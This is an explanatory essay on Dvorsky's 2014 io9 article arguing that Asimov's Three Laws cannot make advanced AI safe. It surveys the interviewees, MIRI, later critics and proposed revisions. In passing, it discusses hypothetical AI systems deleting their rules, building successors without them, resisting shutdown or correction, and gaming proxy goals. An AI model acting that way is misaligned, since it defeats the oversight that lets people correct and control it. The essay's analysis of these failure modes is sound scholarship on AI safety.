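# "Why Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics Can't Protect Us": the 2014 io9 article, its arguments and its reception

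## What does the article say, and who is speaking?

In March 2014, io9, a website about science and science fiction, published George Dvorsky's *Why Asimov’s Three Laws of Robotics Can’t Protect Us*. The article is about the rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) invented for the robots in his stories. Dvorsky asked two AI theorists, Ben Goertzel and Louie Helm, whether such rules could keep a very capable AI safe, and both said no. Their conversation is part of machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. It is also relevant to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

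### The Three Laws

The Laws come in order of priority. The First forbids a robot to injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence as far as the other two allow. Decades later, Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let humanity come to harm through inaction. He had already explored the idea in an early story, "The Evitable Conflict", but first named it in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The change is significant because a robot that ranks humanity above any one person can have a reason to hurt someone.

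The three original Laws first appeared together in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Two men on Mercury need selenium for their life support and casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool that turns out to be dangerous to it. Because Speedy was expensive, its makers had strengthened its Third Law, so at a certain distance from the pool the order and the danger balance and the robot runs in circles. According to The Conversation's *Asimov’s laws of robotics aren’t the moral guidelines they appear to be*, the men break the loop by putting their own lives at risk, which brings in the First Law and overrides the other two. Speedy gets stuck while following the Laws as its makers intended, without anyone misreading a Law or finding a loophole.

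### Goertzel, Helm and MIRI

In 2014 Goertzel was chief scientist of Aidyia Holdings, a financial prediction firm. He had spent years trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Helm was deputy director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and executive editor of *Rockstar Research Magazine*. *MIRI's April 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014), dated 10 April, listed Helm's interview among the institute's news.

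Dvorsky introduces the two men simply as theorists who have thought hard about the subject and does not mention their past connection. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and Goertzel once held the title of Director of Research there. An old biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, describes him as overseeing the direction of the institute's research division. Goertzel gives a more modest account on the IEET site, where he writes that he took the title while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, his AGI project, and never directed any other research there. He gave up the title after the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, but stayed on as an adviser.

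He had also disagreed with the institute in public. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, was replying to people influenced by the institute who had attacked a post about his own project. The "scary idea", as Goertzel summarised it, is that an AGI built without a provably friendly design would probably become a superhuman system with no interest in keeping humans happy, or in keeping them around, because most possible minds do not fit the complex and fragile system of human values. He thought this conclusion followed from its premises, but he rejected the premises. He accepted that advanced AGI carries significant risks, but doubted that "provably" meant much, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions that someone has to judge reasonable. He was also unconvinced by the point about most possible minds, because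 nobody proposes to build a mind at random. Developers would start with a friendly-looking set of goals and a roughly human-like design, then bring the system up with care.

By 2014, MIRI had narrowed its work a good deal. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), its core goal since early 2013 had been to create a research field around the single technical problem of how to get good outcomes from future AI agents with very general abilities, including the ability to improve themselves. It saw the end point as superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. MIRI's later research agenda, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*). MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* allows that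 such systems may be many decades away.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described its mathematical research to Dvorsky in a separate io9 interview, *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won't kill us?* One problem was how a system could rewrite its own algorithms and still keep its original goals. MIRI studied this in toy models, which Muehlhauser said were "very far from how a real AI would work". MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) set a stretch target of $1.7 million in donations for the year, mostly to hire more people for this research. Helm spoke for MIRI in a popular interview even though the same plan continued its policy of cutting back public outreach and leaving it to groups at Oxford, Cambridge, MIT and Berkeley.

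### The interview

Gizmodo Australia reprinted the article in full. Dvorsky opens with three objections of his own: the Laws never properly define "human" or "robot", a robot can unknowingly break them if someone withholds information from it, and an AI of superhuman intelligence would probably find a way to rewrite its own programming. He also takes it as settled that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence in every respect, and that the margin for error will then be very small.

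He first asks how well Asimov foresaw the future. Goertzel expects robots like Asimov's before too long, but notes that in most of the stories the technology stops at human-level machines. He thinks that in reality vastly superhuman machines would follow soon after, so a world where life goes on much as today but with humanoid robots walking about would be short-lived, if it came at all. Helm is concerned with superintelligence, with or without a body, which he calls "a filter that humanity has to pass through eventually". It makes little difference to him whether androids are around for a decade or two before that.

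Dvorsky then asks whether the Laws are at least a useful starting point. Helm finds no inspiration in them and gives a verdict in four points:

- They are inherently adversarial.
- They rest on deontology, the family of moral theories on which duties or rules, and not only consequences, make some acts required or forbidden. Helm considers it a known flawed framework.
- Researchers have rejected them.
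- They fail even in fiction.

Goertzel discusses the last of these more kindly. He says the Laws were meant to fail in interesting ways, and that this made the stories good. He thinks readers can learn from the stories that any attempt to write ethics down as specific rules will leave loopholes. He expects the Laws to fail outside fiction because their terms are ambiguous, so how they are applied depends on the mind interpreting them.

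The next exchange is about "substrate chauvinism", which means giving a mind less moral weight because of what it is made of. Goertzel agrees that the Laws enforce it, while Helm would prefer that nobody build conscious machines.

Helm says that no patch exists for the Laws. He favours approaches with enough "indirect normativity", which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is right instead of a finished list of rules or values. He favours them because such a system could recover from early ethical mistakes, whether the misunderstanding was its own or its programmers'. Muehlhauser gave io9 a different reason to avoid a finished list. He shuddered to think of the ancient Greeks locking the most progressive values of their day into a superintelligence, and he felt much the same about locking in ours.

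Dvorsky writes that Goertzel echoes Helm here, which is half true. Goertzel does think it "probably hopeless" to put a set of precepts at the core of a flexible AGI, but he wants to replace them with an intuitive and adaptive sense of ethics, using rules as a rough guide to applying it. He says people work this way, with the rules they learn nudging moral instincts they would have had without any teaching. This is closer to a character than to the well-specified procedure Helm wants. Neither gives any detail on how to build what he proposes.

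The main disagreement is over the last question, how to build safe AI. Goertzel says that very few AGI researchers believe anyone could guarantee total safety, and that most of them don't mind, since "there are no guarantees in this life". Dvorsky's introduction, by contrast, was about how to guarantee it. Goertzel adds that theorising about the ethics of AGI is hard because there is no good theory of ethics and no really good theory of AGI. He would build early systems, experiment on them and develop the theory from the results. He points out that the cavemen who invented language did not first work out a formal theory of how it would affect their society.

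Helm argues that safe AI is not yet an engineering problem. He borrows from Muehlhauser the idea that problems tend to move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. For now, he thinks the job is to restate questions about intelligence, identity and value in mathematics precise enough to be wrong. He doubts that philosophy can do this alone, since it has made little progress in 3,000 years, but he also thinks people understand too little to start programming a solution.

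Dvorsky writes, between these two answers, that the men are "on the same page". Goertzel and Helm do agree that nobody knew enough, but they give opposite advice about what to do next. Goertzel would build in order to understand, while Helm wants much of the understanding first. Their disagreement is close to the dispute of 2010, though nothing in the article suggests that dispute took place.

Much of the dispute depends on whether people would survive early mistakes. The cavemen could get language wrong for a while without disaster. Muehlhauser told io9 that if people could tinker with different methods of control, make many mistakes and learn from them, perhaps 50 years of research would be enough to control a self-improving AI. He feared they would not get the chance, for two reasons. The first is a "computing overhang", in which hardware keeps getting cheaper before anyone finds the algorithms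 for general intelligence, so whoever finds them can run a huge number of copies at once. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself, becomes better at designing AI, and repeats the process. In either case, Goertzel's experiments could get out of control before anyone had learned much from them. If progress is gradual, those experiments look like ordinary science, and Helm's programme risks producing theory about machines nobody builds. Dvorsky had both halves of this argument from his own interviews but did not connect them.

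### What the article gets wrong

The article opens by saying that 50 years have passed since Asimov devised the Laws. The figure should be 72, since the article dates "Runaround" to 1942 a few lines later. The error did not come from the Australian reprint, because a repost on the Lifeboat Foundation's site that credits Dvorsky and io9 begins the same way.

Two other statements are imprecise. Dvorsky calls the Laws the first genuine attempt to make machines of greater-than-human intelligence safe, shortly after Goertzel has told him that machine intelligence doesn't exceed the human level in most of Asimov's worlds. He also says that in the fiction the rules "could not be bypassed, over-written, or revised". The robots' makers could revise them, though the robots themselves could not. In "Little Lost Robot", the engineers build several robots whose First Law omits the clause about inaction,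 because ordinary robots kept destroying themselves to rescue people from radiation that was not hurting them.

None of that affects the argument much, but the article's treatment of Asimov's own opinion is a more serious matter. Dvorsky writes that Asimov still believed in 1981 that the Laws could actually work. His evidence is a quotation from a one-page guest commentary Asimov wrote that year for Compute!, a magazine for owners of home computers. In it Asimov says that people often ask him whether anyone will really use his Laws to govern robots once robots are flexible enough to choose between courses of action. He answers yes, because "rational human beings" have no other way of dealing with robots, or with anything else.

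On its own this reads like a confident forecast about engineering. In the essay it is the conclusion of an argument about tools. Asimov denies that he deserves much credit for the Laws, since everyone is dimly aware of them already and he merely put them into short sentences. They apply, he says, to every tool that people use, and he works the idea through with a knife:

- A knife must be safe to use, so it has a handle. Nobody would use one that cut off the user's fingers.
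- It must be effective, so it has a sharp edge, provided the edge is safe.
- It must last, so the maker chooses a tough material that does not snap, provided the toughness spoils neither safety nor effectiveness.

These are the First, Second and Third Laws in the same order of priority, with effectiveness in place of obedience and durability in place of self-preservation. Asimov then finds the pattern in the United States Constitution. Its drafters wanted a document that would not subject Americans to tyranny, would respond to the people's needs as far as safety allowed, and would last, through amendments, as far as the first two aims allowed. He even applies the pattern to a person's diet, exercise and job. The answer that Dvorsky quotes comes after these examples. In the essay it starts with "Consequently", which the article leaves out.

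The article also leaves out the next and last sentence of the essay. Asimov writes there that when he gives this answer, he always remembers, sadly, that human beings are not always rational.

With that sentence restored, the "yes" is conditional. Asimov describes what sensible people would demand of any robot, and he admits that people may not be sensible. This hardly supports a prediction that robots will in fact obey the Laws. Still, Dvorsky has not reversed Asimov's view, because Asimov expresses doubt about people in the last sentence but none in the essay about the Laws themselves. He does not mention vague terms or orders that conflict with other duties, though he had been writing stories about such problems for forty years.

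The knife comparison also leaves out a step, and Dvorsky could have used the comparison against Asimov had he quoted more of the essay. A knife's maker decides what counts as safe. But people asked Asimov about robots that choose for themselves among courses of action, and such a robot has to judge what counts as harm each time it acts.

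## Do its arguments against the Three Laws hold up?

Helm gives io9 several verdicts on the Laws but very little reasoning. Most of the reasoning is in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 book chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm. They ask what would happen if someone gave a moral theory to a machine too powerful to stop. They expect every theory they examine to produce a world that nobody wants, and they treat rules like Asimov's as one of several cases.

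### The Golem Genie

In Muehlhauser and Helm's main thought experiment, an unstoppably powerful genie says it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce exactly, throughout the universe and for ever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone suggests. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows its maker's instructions exactly, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

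The genie is dangerous because it combines the power to reach its goals by methods no human would think of with a literal reading of its instructions, with no common sense to fill in what the speaker meant. If you ask it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving a single blissful experience. If you ask it to minimise human suffering, it could do so by painlessly killing everyone. If you ask it to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground, because people's existing desires are inconsistent and clash with one another.

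All three of these instructions are about consequences and none is a rule of conduct, so the thought experiment gives no reason to think that rules are worse than the alternatives. Muehlhauser and Helm list Kantian deontology, the best-known theory of duty, among the many theories they have no space to examine, and say in a footnote that they believe it would fail too.

John Danaher, who rebuilt the argument premise by premise in an essay on the IEET site, notes where a critic could resist it. The argument assumes that the machine will be vastly more powerful than people, but some think engineers could confine even a superintelligent system so that it couldn't act on the world. It also assumes that a machine's goals can be separated from the machinery that carries them out. Finally, it assumes that the machine would follow its instructions literally, which nobody in 2012 could check against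 a machine of the kind the chapter describes.

### Four arguments against rules

The chapter's case against rules in particular takes up about a page and begins with conflicts and gaps. If two rules conflict, the machine must break one, and if no rule covers a situation, the results may be unintended. Even a single rule can conflict with itself, as when a machine must never harm humans but every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. Asimov ranked the Laws to settle conflicts between them, but the ranking doesn't help when every option breaks the same Law.

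The Laws are also ambiguous, because people disagree about what "harm" and "humans" mean in "Do not harm humans." A programmer could replace "harm" with something measurable, such as pain signals in the nervous system, but a powerful machine that followed the rule literally could comply by numbing everyone.

The remaining two arguments depend on whether the programmers put the rules inside the goal system, the part of the design that determines which outcomes the machine works towards. If the rules are outside it, a sufficiently capable machine will try to get rid of any rule that blocks the most efficient route to a goal. It might delete the rule's code or build a second machine without the rule. To prevent this, the programmers would have to out-think something more intelligent than they are. If the rules are inside the goal system, the machine has no motive to remove them, but it pursues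 whatever they literally specify. Any ambiguity in "harm" or "human" may then lead it to use all of its ability to pursue an outcome the programmers didn't intend.

The argument about obstacles is convincing for a machine that has goals of its own and prohibitions added afterwards. Dvorsky's version, in which a superhuman AI would surely work out how to revise its core programming, is weaker because an AI that can revise a goal may have no reason to. A machine that aims to keep people safe would normally predict that deleting this aim would leave people less safe, which gives it a reason to keep the aim.

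Peter Hankins, who writes the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, made a related argument in 2009. He wrote that to apply the Laws, a robot must pick the sensible interpretation and the relevant consequences out of endless possibilities, and that any faculty that can do this would also let the robot choose whether to obey. He admitted that this was hardly a knock-down argument. It has the same gap, because a robot that is able to disobey does not necessarily have a motive to do so.

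Asimov's robots have the Laws built in as basic drives, so ambiguity is a more serious problem for them than conflict. Conflict looks easier to fix, and one later author has tried to fix it.

### Two sinking cars

Two people, A and B, are trapped in sinking cars, and a robot has time to attempt only one rescue. An attempt to save A would succeed with probability 0.9, and an attempt to save B with probability 0.6. Anyone the robot does not try to reach will drown. If a death counts as 1, the expected harm is as follows:

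| The robot's choice | Expected harm to A | Expected harm to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to save A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Try to save B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Try neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The robot breaks the First Law in every row, because it lets at least one person come to harm. The Law does not rank breaches, so under it, trying to save A is no better than standing on the bank.

In *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (2025), Izak Tait of Auckland University of Technology proposes a fix for this kind of case and illustrates it with two sinking cars, though without the probabilities. He thinks the Laws' underlying principles are sound, but that the Laws fail because their language is vague. His revised First Law requires an AI to choose an option that keeps the expected physical and psychological damage to each identifiable person below a threshold. He points out that without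 a threshold, even annoyance might count as harm and the robot could never act.

The limit applies to each person separately, so a medical robot may not kill one patient to give the organs to several others. It does not apply when the person gives informed consent, which makes surgery possible. If no option keeps everyone below the threshold, the AI must minimise the total expected damage "in lexicographic order", comparing options on one criterion first and using the next only to break ties. Tait leaves the threshold, the period over which the AI looks ahead and the exact ordering to each country's legal authorities.

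In the example, every option leaves someone with an expected harm of 1.0, so no option passes a threshold of 1.0 or lower. The robot then falls back on the option with the lowest total, 1.1, and tries to save A.

It does so, at least, under the rule as Tait words it, but his formula for the rule, which he calls "iron-clad", gives a different result. The formula's fallback considers only actions that leave *every* person's expected harm at or above the threshold. Trying to save A leaves A's at just 0.1, so any threshold above 0.1 rules out the best option. With a threshold between 0.1 and 0.4, the robot tries to save B. Above 0.4, only inaction is left, and both people drown.

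The formula has a similar fault in how it treats consent. It permits any action to which at least one person has validly consented, whatever the action does to anyone else. If A consented to the robot doing nothing, the formula would permit the robot to let B drown, even though B hadn't agreed to anything.

Tait could correct both faults by changing a few symbols. A human reader can tell from his prose what he meant, but a Golem Genie would follow the formula as written.

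If Tait makes the corrections, Helm's claim that no patch exists is too strong where duties conflict, since one fallback clause settles a case that the original Law leaves unresolved. But most of the difficulty is now in choosing the numbers. Counting a death as 1 avoided the question of what harm is. Tait's formula needs a rate of damage for each person at each moment, with bodily and mental damage on one scale. Somebody would have to decide how a survivor's brain injury compares with a death, and whether to include the grief of B's family in the total. Courts already judge foreseeable harm in negligence cases, as Tait notes, but they have no such scale to give to a machine.

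Making the machine comply is a separate problem. Tait describes his Laws as an external filter on actions that works regardless of the system's motives. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a powerful machine to get around such a filter. The filter could also forbid attempts to disable it, but only if it detected them. Tait's Laws allow an AI to resist shutdown or modification when resisting would better satisfy the First or Second Law, so an AI with a mistaken estimate of harm could resist people trying to correct that estimate. Tait's revision does not show that a safe patch exists for a machine as powerful as the one Helm has in mind.

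### What "inherently adversarial" means

Helm also calls the Laws "inherently adversarial" without explaining the phrase, and Hankins wrote in 2017 that he did not really understand it. The likely source is *Creating Friendly AI*, a much earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the approach to machine ethics that Helm's chapter favours. That work has a section on getting beyond "the adversarial attitude" and uses the same example of a golem and a dish, borrowed from a Terry Pratchett novel.

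Yudkowsky objected that people worry about an AI as they would about a human who might rebel, and so pile up safeguards that matter only once the AI has already acquired the wrong goals. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. People who decide to cross a street don't worry that they will misread their own decision and pave the street over, because the wish and the understanding behind it belong to the same mind. He wanted builders to give an AI that understanding instead of a carefully worded order. He did not reject all safeguards. He thought an AI with the right aims should help build them, since stray radiation could flip a bit in its memory and change it for the worse.

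On this reading, the charge fits the Laws if they restrain a robot that would otherwise act differently. Asimov's comparison with a knife suggests instead that safety is part of being a good tool, so the Laws don't restrain the robot. This view fits the First Law well, but it fits the Second less well because that Law makes a robot carry out orders whether or not it shares their purpose.

### Helm's alternative

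The 2012 chapter rejects two approaches before reaching indirect normativity, the one Helm prefers. It uses the Golem Genie to argue against a finished list of principles. It objects to learning ethics from examples because a machine may learn the wrong lesson, and it quotes an old story about a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks in a forest. The tank photographs were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

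The chapter puts forward Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. An AI built this way would try to work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where those improved wishes agree. This leaves room for moral progress, and it may remove some contradictions, since people who notice that their preferences conflict sometimes revise them.

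Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they do not know which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to start from or how far different people's values would converge. They ask whether a computer could carry out the process at all, and whether it could do so without causing unacceptable harm. They also ask how to build the result into a machine's goals, and how confident anyone could be that the machine would keep those goals while improving itself.

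Several of these problems are also objections to the Laws. "Knew more" and "the people we wished we were" are no more precise than "harm", and a machine that takes instructions literally would need exact definitions of them too. Extrapolation has the advantage that a mistake in people's present values need not be permanent, though a mistake in the procedure itself might be. The chapter is more cautious about this than Helm was with io9, and lists as an open question how well our values would survive an imperfect extrapolation.

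### Does anyone take deontology seriously?

Helm's boldest claim about moral philosophy is that rule-abiding ethics is "a broken foundation", as he puts it in the interview reprinted by Gizmodo Australia. He adds that the few philosophers still trying to fix it are mostly people who also defend intelligent design and divine command theory (the view that God's commands make acts right or wrong), and that no one takes them seriously.

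Survey evidence contradicts this. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a survey from late 2009, completed by 931 of the 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments. Deontology came first among the three main theories of ethics, with 25.9% accepting or leaning towards it, compared with 23.6% for consequentialism and 18.2% for virtue ethics, which is about good character. The other 32.3% gave some other answer. These results appeared online in December 2013, three months before the interview.

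The survey results also make the religious connection unlikely. Only 14.6% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, so nearly nine in ten theists would have had to be deontologists for theists to make up even half of the deontologists. Bourget and Chalmers list the fifty strongest correlations between philosophical views, and none of them involves deontology.

A larger survey in 2020 allowed people to endorse more than one theory. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% and virtue ethics 37.0%. The shares who endorsed only that theory are 19.7%, 21.4% and 25.0%, respectively. The two surveys covered different groups, so they do not show a trend, but both contradict the claim that no one takes deontology seriously.

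Popularity does not make a theory true, and a philosopher can be a deontologist without wanting to run a robot on the Three Laws. Helm's chapter argues against deontology, citing research suggesting that people's rule-based moral judgements are largely emotional and often rationalised afterwards. This is a respectable position, but the dispute is still open, and Helm presented it to io9's readers as settled.

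It is also doubtful how deontological the Laws are. Many deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, but the First Law forbids both in one sentence. Asimov had a practical reason for forbidding both, as Hankins explains in his 2017 reply on Conscious Entities. Without the clause about inaction, a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing it had time to catch the weight, and then choose not to.

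Hankins's main reply to Helm is that consequentialists need rules too. Hankins, a consequentialist of a sort himself, thinks nobody can correctly assess the endless consequences of every action, so the aim of producing good outcomes has to be translated into rules an agent can follow. He doubts that superintelligence would change this, even in principle. Tait's revision supports the point, because it has to limit how far ahead the AI looks. Otherwise the AI might spend its whole existence modelling the results of one action.

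None of this shows that Asimov's own laws would work, and Hankins does not claim that it does. He objects that the First Law has no limit in scope, so a robot that followed it strictly would probably ignore its owner and leave for the nearest famine or war zone. He suggests a much more modest replacement, in which a machine should carry out its plan. If a human turns up unexpectedly, it should sound an alarm and try to return to a resting state, and if returning causes further trouble, it should power down.

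### Have researchers rejected the Laws?

Helm's claim that machine ethicists consider the Laws an unsatisfactory basis for their subject is better supported. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued this in papers of 2008 and 2011. By Tait's account, she wanted to replace the Laws or absorb them into a richer framework that sets out obligations, prohibitions and permissions explicitly and allows one to override another. She rejected Asimov's rules but kept to deontology, which bases ethics on duties. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves cite her, with two co-authors, for an approach based on W. D. Ross's "prima facie duties", which are binding unless a weightier duty overrides them.

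Other researchers took the Laws as a starting point. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, which Tait describes as turning "do not harm" into a constraint on planning software. The software searches for a series of actions that will complete its task, and the constraint rules out any plan that leads to a harmful state, however well the plan would complete the task. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello used deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, to prove that an action is permitted or required under a given code. A computer can check these proofs, and the method works for codes like Asimov's, among others.

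This work does not solve the problem of defining harm, because a planner can avoid only the states that someone has labelled harmful. But it shows that "rejected by researchers" is true of Asimov's Three Laws as a foundation for machine ethics and misleading about rules in general. Helm's chapter cites an earlier paper by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello to support its conclusion that the design of a goal system must be explicit to be safe.

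## How was the article shared and answered, and what did it add?

Several sites passed on Dvorsky's article, but none gives a count of views or shares, so it is impossible to say how many people read it. Gizmodo Australia ran the full text. The Lifeboat Foundation posted the first paragraph and the Laws with a link to the rest. In MIRI's April newsletter, Muehlhauser mentioned Helm's interview in one line. In the next, he warned that the interviewer's editing had introduced several errors into his own interview with another outlet. He gave no such warning about the io9 piece, so MIRI was probably content with how Dvorsky had quoted Helm.

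Bloggers wrote longer responses. Rad Geek (2014), in *Robot in Czech*, replied to a shared link to the article and reposted much of the reply in December 2015. Hankins was still discussing the interview on Conscious Entities in 2017.

### Did anyone believe in the Laws?

Dvorsky writes that some people praise the Laws as a ready-made way to prevent a robot apocalypse, but he doesn't name anyone who does. If nobody did, he would only be refuting a plot device from Asimov's fiction.

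Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that people believed Asimov's Laws could protect us. Business Insider's *REMINDER* (undated) mentions an acquaintance who was relieved that the Laws existed, as if they offered real protection. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) opens by complaining that people who raise machine ethics often hear that Asimov already solved the problem. Anderson's *75 years on, Asimov's 'Three Laws of Robotics' need updating* (2017) reports that South Korea proposed a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007 that reflected the Laws. Dvorsky was answering a belief that some people held, though it is hard to say how common it was.

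### What earlier critics had said

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists three assumptions behind the Laws and considers all of them flawed: that programmers are willing to install the Laws, that they are able to, and that machines cannot bypass the Laws on their own. Popular critics before Dvorsky mostly concentrated on the assumptions about programmers.

In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), the strategist Peter W. Singer (not the philosopher Peter Singer) doubted that they were willing. He pointed out that much of the funding for robotics came from the military, which wanted robots that could kill and had no use for a survival instinct in machines it sent on dangerous missions. It also wouldn't want robots that obeyed just anyone. Singer asked whether he really wanted Osama bin Laden to be able to order his robot about. He also quoted Rodney Brooks of the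 robot maker iRobot, who said his robots did not follow the Laws because he couldn't build them in. Singer thought the more urgent question was about the people behind the machines, and asked where a young roboticist could find a code of ethics.

The most thorough of the early critiques is *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article in the magazine IEEE Computer by the Australian consultant Roger Clarke. Clarke treated the stories as one long thought experiment in engineering and sorted the failures in them by cause. In one of his practical examples, someone tells a robot to do nothing until it hears its name. If the order suspends everything else, including the First Law, a burglar can disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

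Clarke also noticed that Asimov's robots follow rules that Asimov never listed. For example, a robot must not help build another robot that lacks the Laws, or the scheme would fail within a generation. When Clarke wrote out the missing rules, he had seven laws, and he did not expect even those to be enough. He concluded that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots.

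That conclusion is too strong. Asimov wrote about the occasions when the Laws went wrong, because a robot that fetched the selenium without trouble would not give him much of a plot. Plots chosen for their failures can show how rules might fail, but not how often they would, or that no better rules exist. Helm's remark that the Laws fail "even in fiction" has the same weakness.

Clarke also considered how robots might get around their rules. In his reading of the later novels, the Zeroth Law makes the robots paternalistic. They start to count themselves as human, and they could take over without force because people would become placid and stop mattering. He worried that robots built with late twentieth-century values might make it hard for a later culture to change those values. Muehlhauser made the same point to io9 twenty years later, using the ancient Greeks as his example.

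The nearest precedent came from Helm's own organisation, MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. In July 2004 it launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) presented the film as a chance to interest more people in strong AI, roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. He described the constraints in the film as extremely dangerous and contrasted them with the institute's plan to create "a mind that is humane in nature". The site was to offer articles, weekly polls and a reading list, and Boing Boing (2004) posted a notice about it on the day the film opened.

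Dvorsky's article was not the first to test the Laws against very capable AI. Its contribution was journalistic. Dvorsky interviewed two people who worked on general AI, and they disagreed about what to do next. The 2004 site, by contrast, was an advocacy campaign by an institute with its own alternative to promote, and Singer's experts built or studied robots. Helm told Dvorsky that humanoid robots were largely irrelevant, whereas Singer had written about armed drones.

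Because of this change of subject, the article hardly considers whether developers would install a good safety rule if they had one. That is a weakness, because Singer's objection applies to any rule that interferes with what a customer is paying for, however clever the machine.

### After 2014

Popular discussion of the Laws continued after the io9 article. In November 2015, Computerphile released *Why Asimov's Laws of Robotics Don't Work*, an eight-minute video with Rob Miles. According to Mind Matters' *The Three Laws of Robotics Have Failed the Robots*, the video's message was that Asimov's books are all about the ways the Laws go wrong. Goertzel had made much the same point to io9.

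In 2017, the 75th anniversary of "Runaround" prompted several articles about ordinary robots. Anderson asked which machines the Laws should cover. A robot vacuum cleaner seems too simple to need them. At the other extreme, a surgical device made of DNA and proteins might merge with the patient so fully that nobody could tell whether it was still a separate robot. He wanted a much more comprehensive set of laws, but thought nobody could implement them without significant advances in AI.

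The Conversation objected, more convincingly, that an elderly person may reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring. If a care robot respects that choice and lets its owner go for a steep walk, it breaks the First Law by failing to act. Most critics, including Goertzel, complain that the Laws are vague, but a perfect definition of "harm" would only make the robot override such choices more reliably. Everyone can agree that a broken hip is harm and still think the robot should not intervene.

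Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed replacing such rules with a measure they call empowerment. *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, an essay about the proposal reprinted in Scientific American, defines empowerment as being able to affect a situation and knowing that you can. A robot would try to preserve its own options and those of the people around it. It would normally avoid pushing anyone, because a push reduces a person's control, but it would push someone out of the path of a falling object, because a serious injury would reduce that control far more. Locking people up for their own protection, as the robots do in *I, Robot*, would score badly.

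The measure is useful because the researchers can express it in quantities, which nobody has managed for "harm". But it doesn't obviously help with the steep walk. A bad fall could reduce what the owner can do for years, while stopping them at the door reduces it only today, so a robot that looked far enough ahead might still lock the door. The essay says that much work remains before the idea leads to safe behaviour in all respects.

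Neither Anderson nor The Conversation mentions Dvorsky's article or discusses superintelligence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) still included the Three Laws among its frequently asked questions. Its answer partly repeats a familiar objection, asking whether a home robot should stop you from going out into traffic when keeping you indoors might also harm you. It also lists problems that a set of rules would not address, including competitive pressures and proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what its makers want. The mention of competitive pressures returns to Singer's point about willingness, which the io9 article had mostly dropped.

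### What if the Laws worked?

All these critics worry that the Laws would fail to protect people. Rad Geek's reply, the strongest the article received, made the opposite complaint.

Rad Geek admires the Laws as a literary device that let Asimov write puzzles about robot psychology when most robot stories were about killers. As an engineering proposal, however, Rad Geek calls them "utterly, irreparably immoral". The objection is to the Laws' purpose, not to loopholes or vague definitions. They are meant to create sensitive, intelligent beings whose minds, from the beginning, make them perfect slaves who will sacrifice themselves for their owners. Rad Geek would therefore rather the Laws failed than worked perfectly. A human slave can at least hope to revolt or be freed, but the makers of these robots have removed that hope. Rad Geek thinks anyone who builds such a society and lives off its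 labour deserves to die at the hands of the machines. Rad Geek considers the Zeroth Law even worse, because Asimov introduced it to let robots commit an atrocity against the people of Earth for the good of humanity.

The title of the post, *Robot in Czech*, refers to the word's origin. Clarke explains that "robot" derives from a Czech word for forced work, and that the playwright Karel Čapek made it famous in *R.U.R.* (1921), in which manufactured workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Asimov had grown tired of stories like that one, and his Laws prevented robots from rebelling but still forced them to work.

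Clarke also states that the Second Law makes robots slaves to humans, but this does not trouble him much. When he returns to the point, he observes that having to keep instructing robot slaves would be "inefficient and tiresome". The philosopher Chris Stokes of Wuhan University takes the problem more seriously. In a paper quoted by Mind Matters, he argues that the Second Law fails because it is unethical to keep sentient beings as slaves, and that the Third fails because it leads to permanent social stratification.

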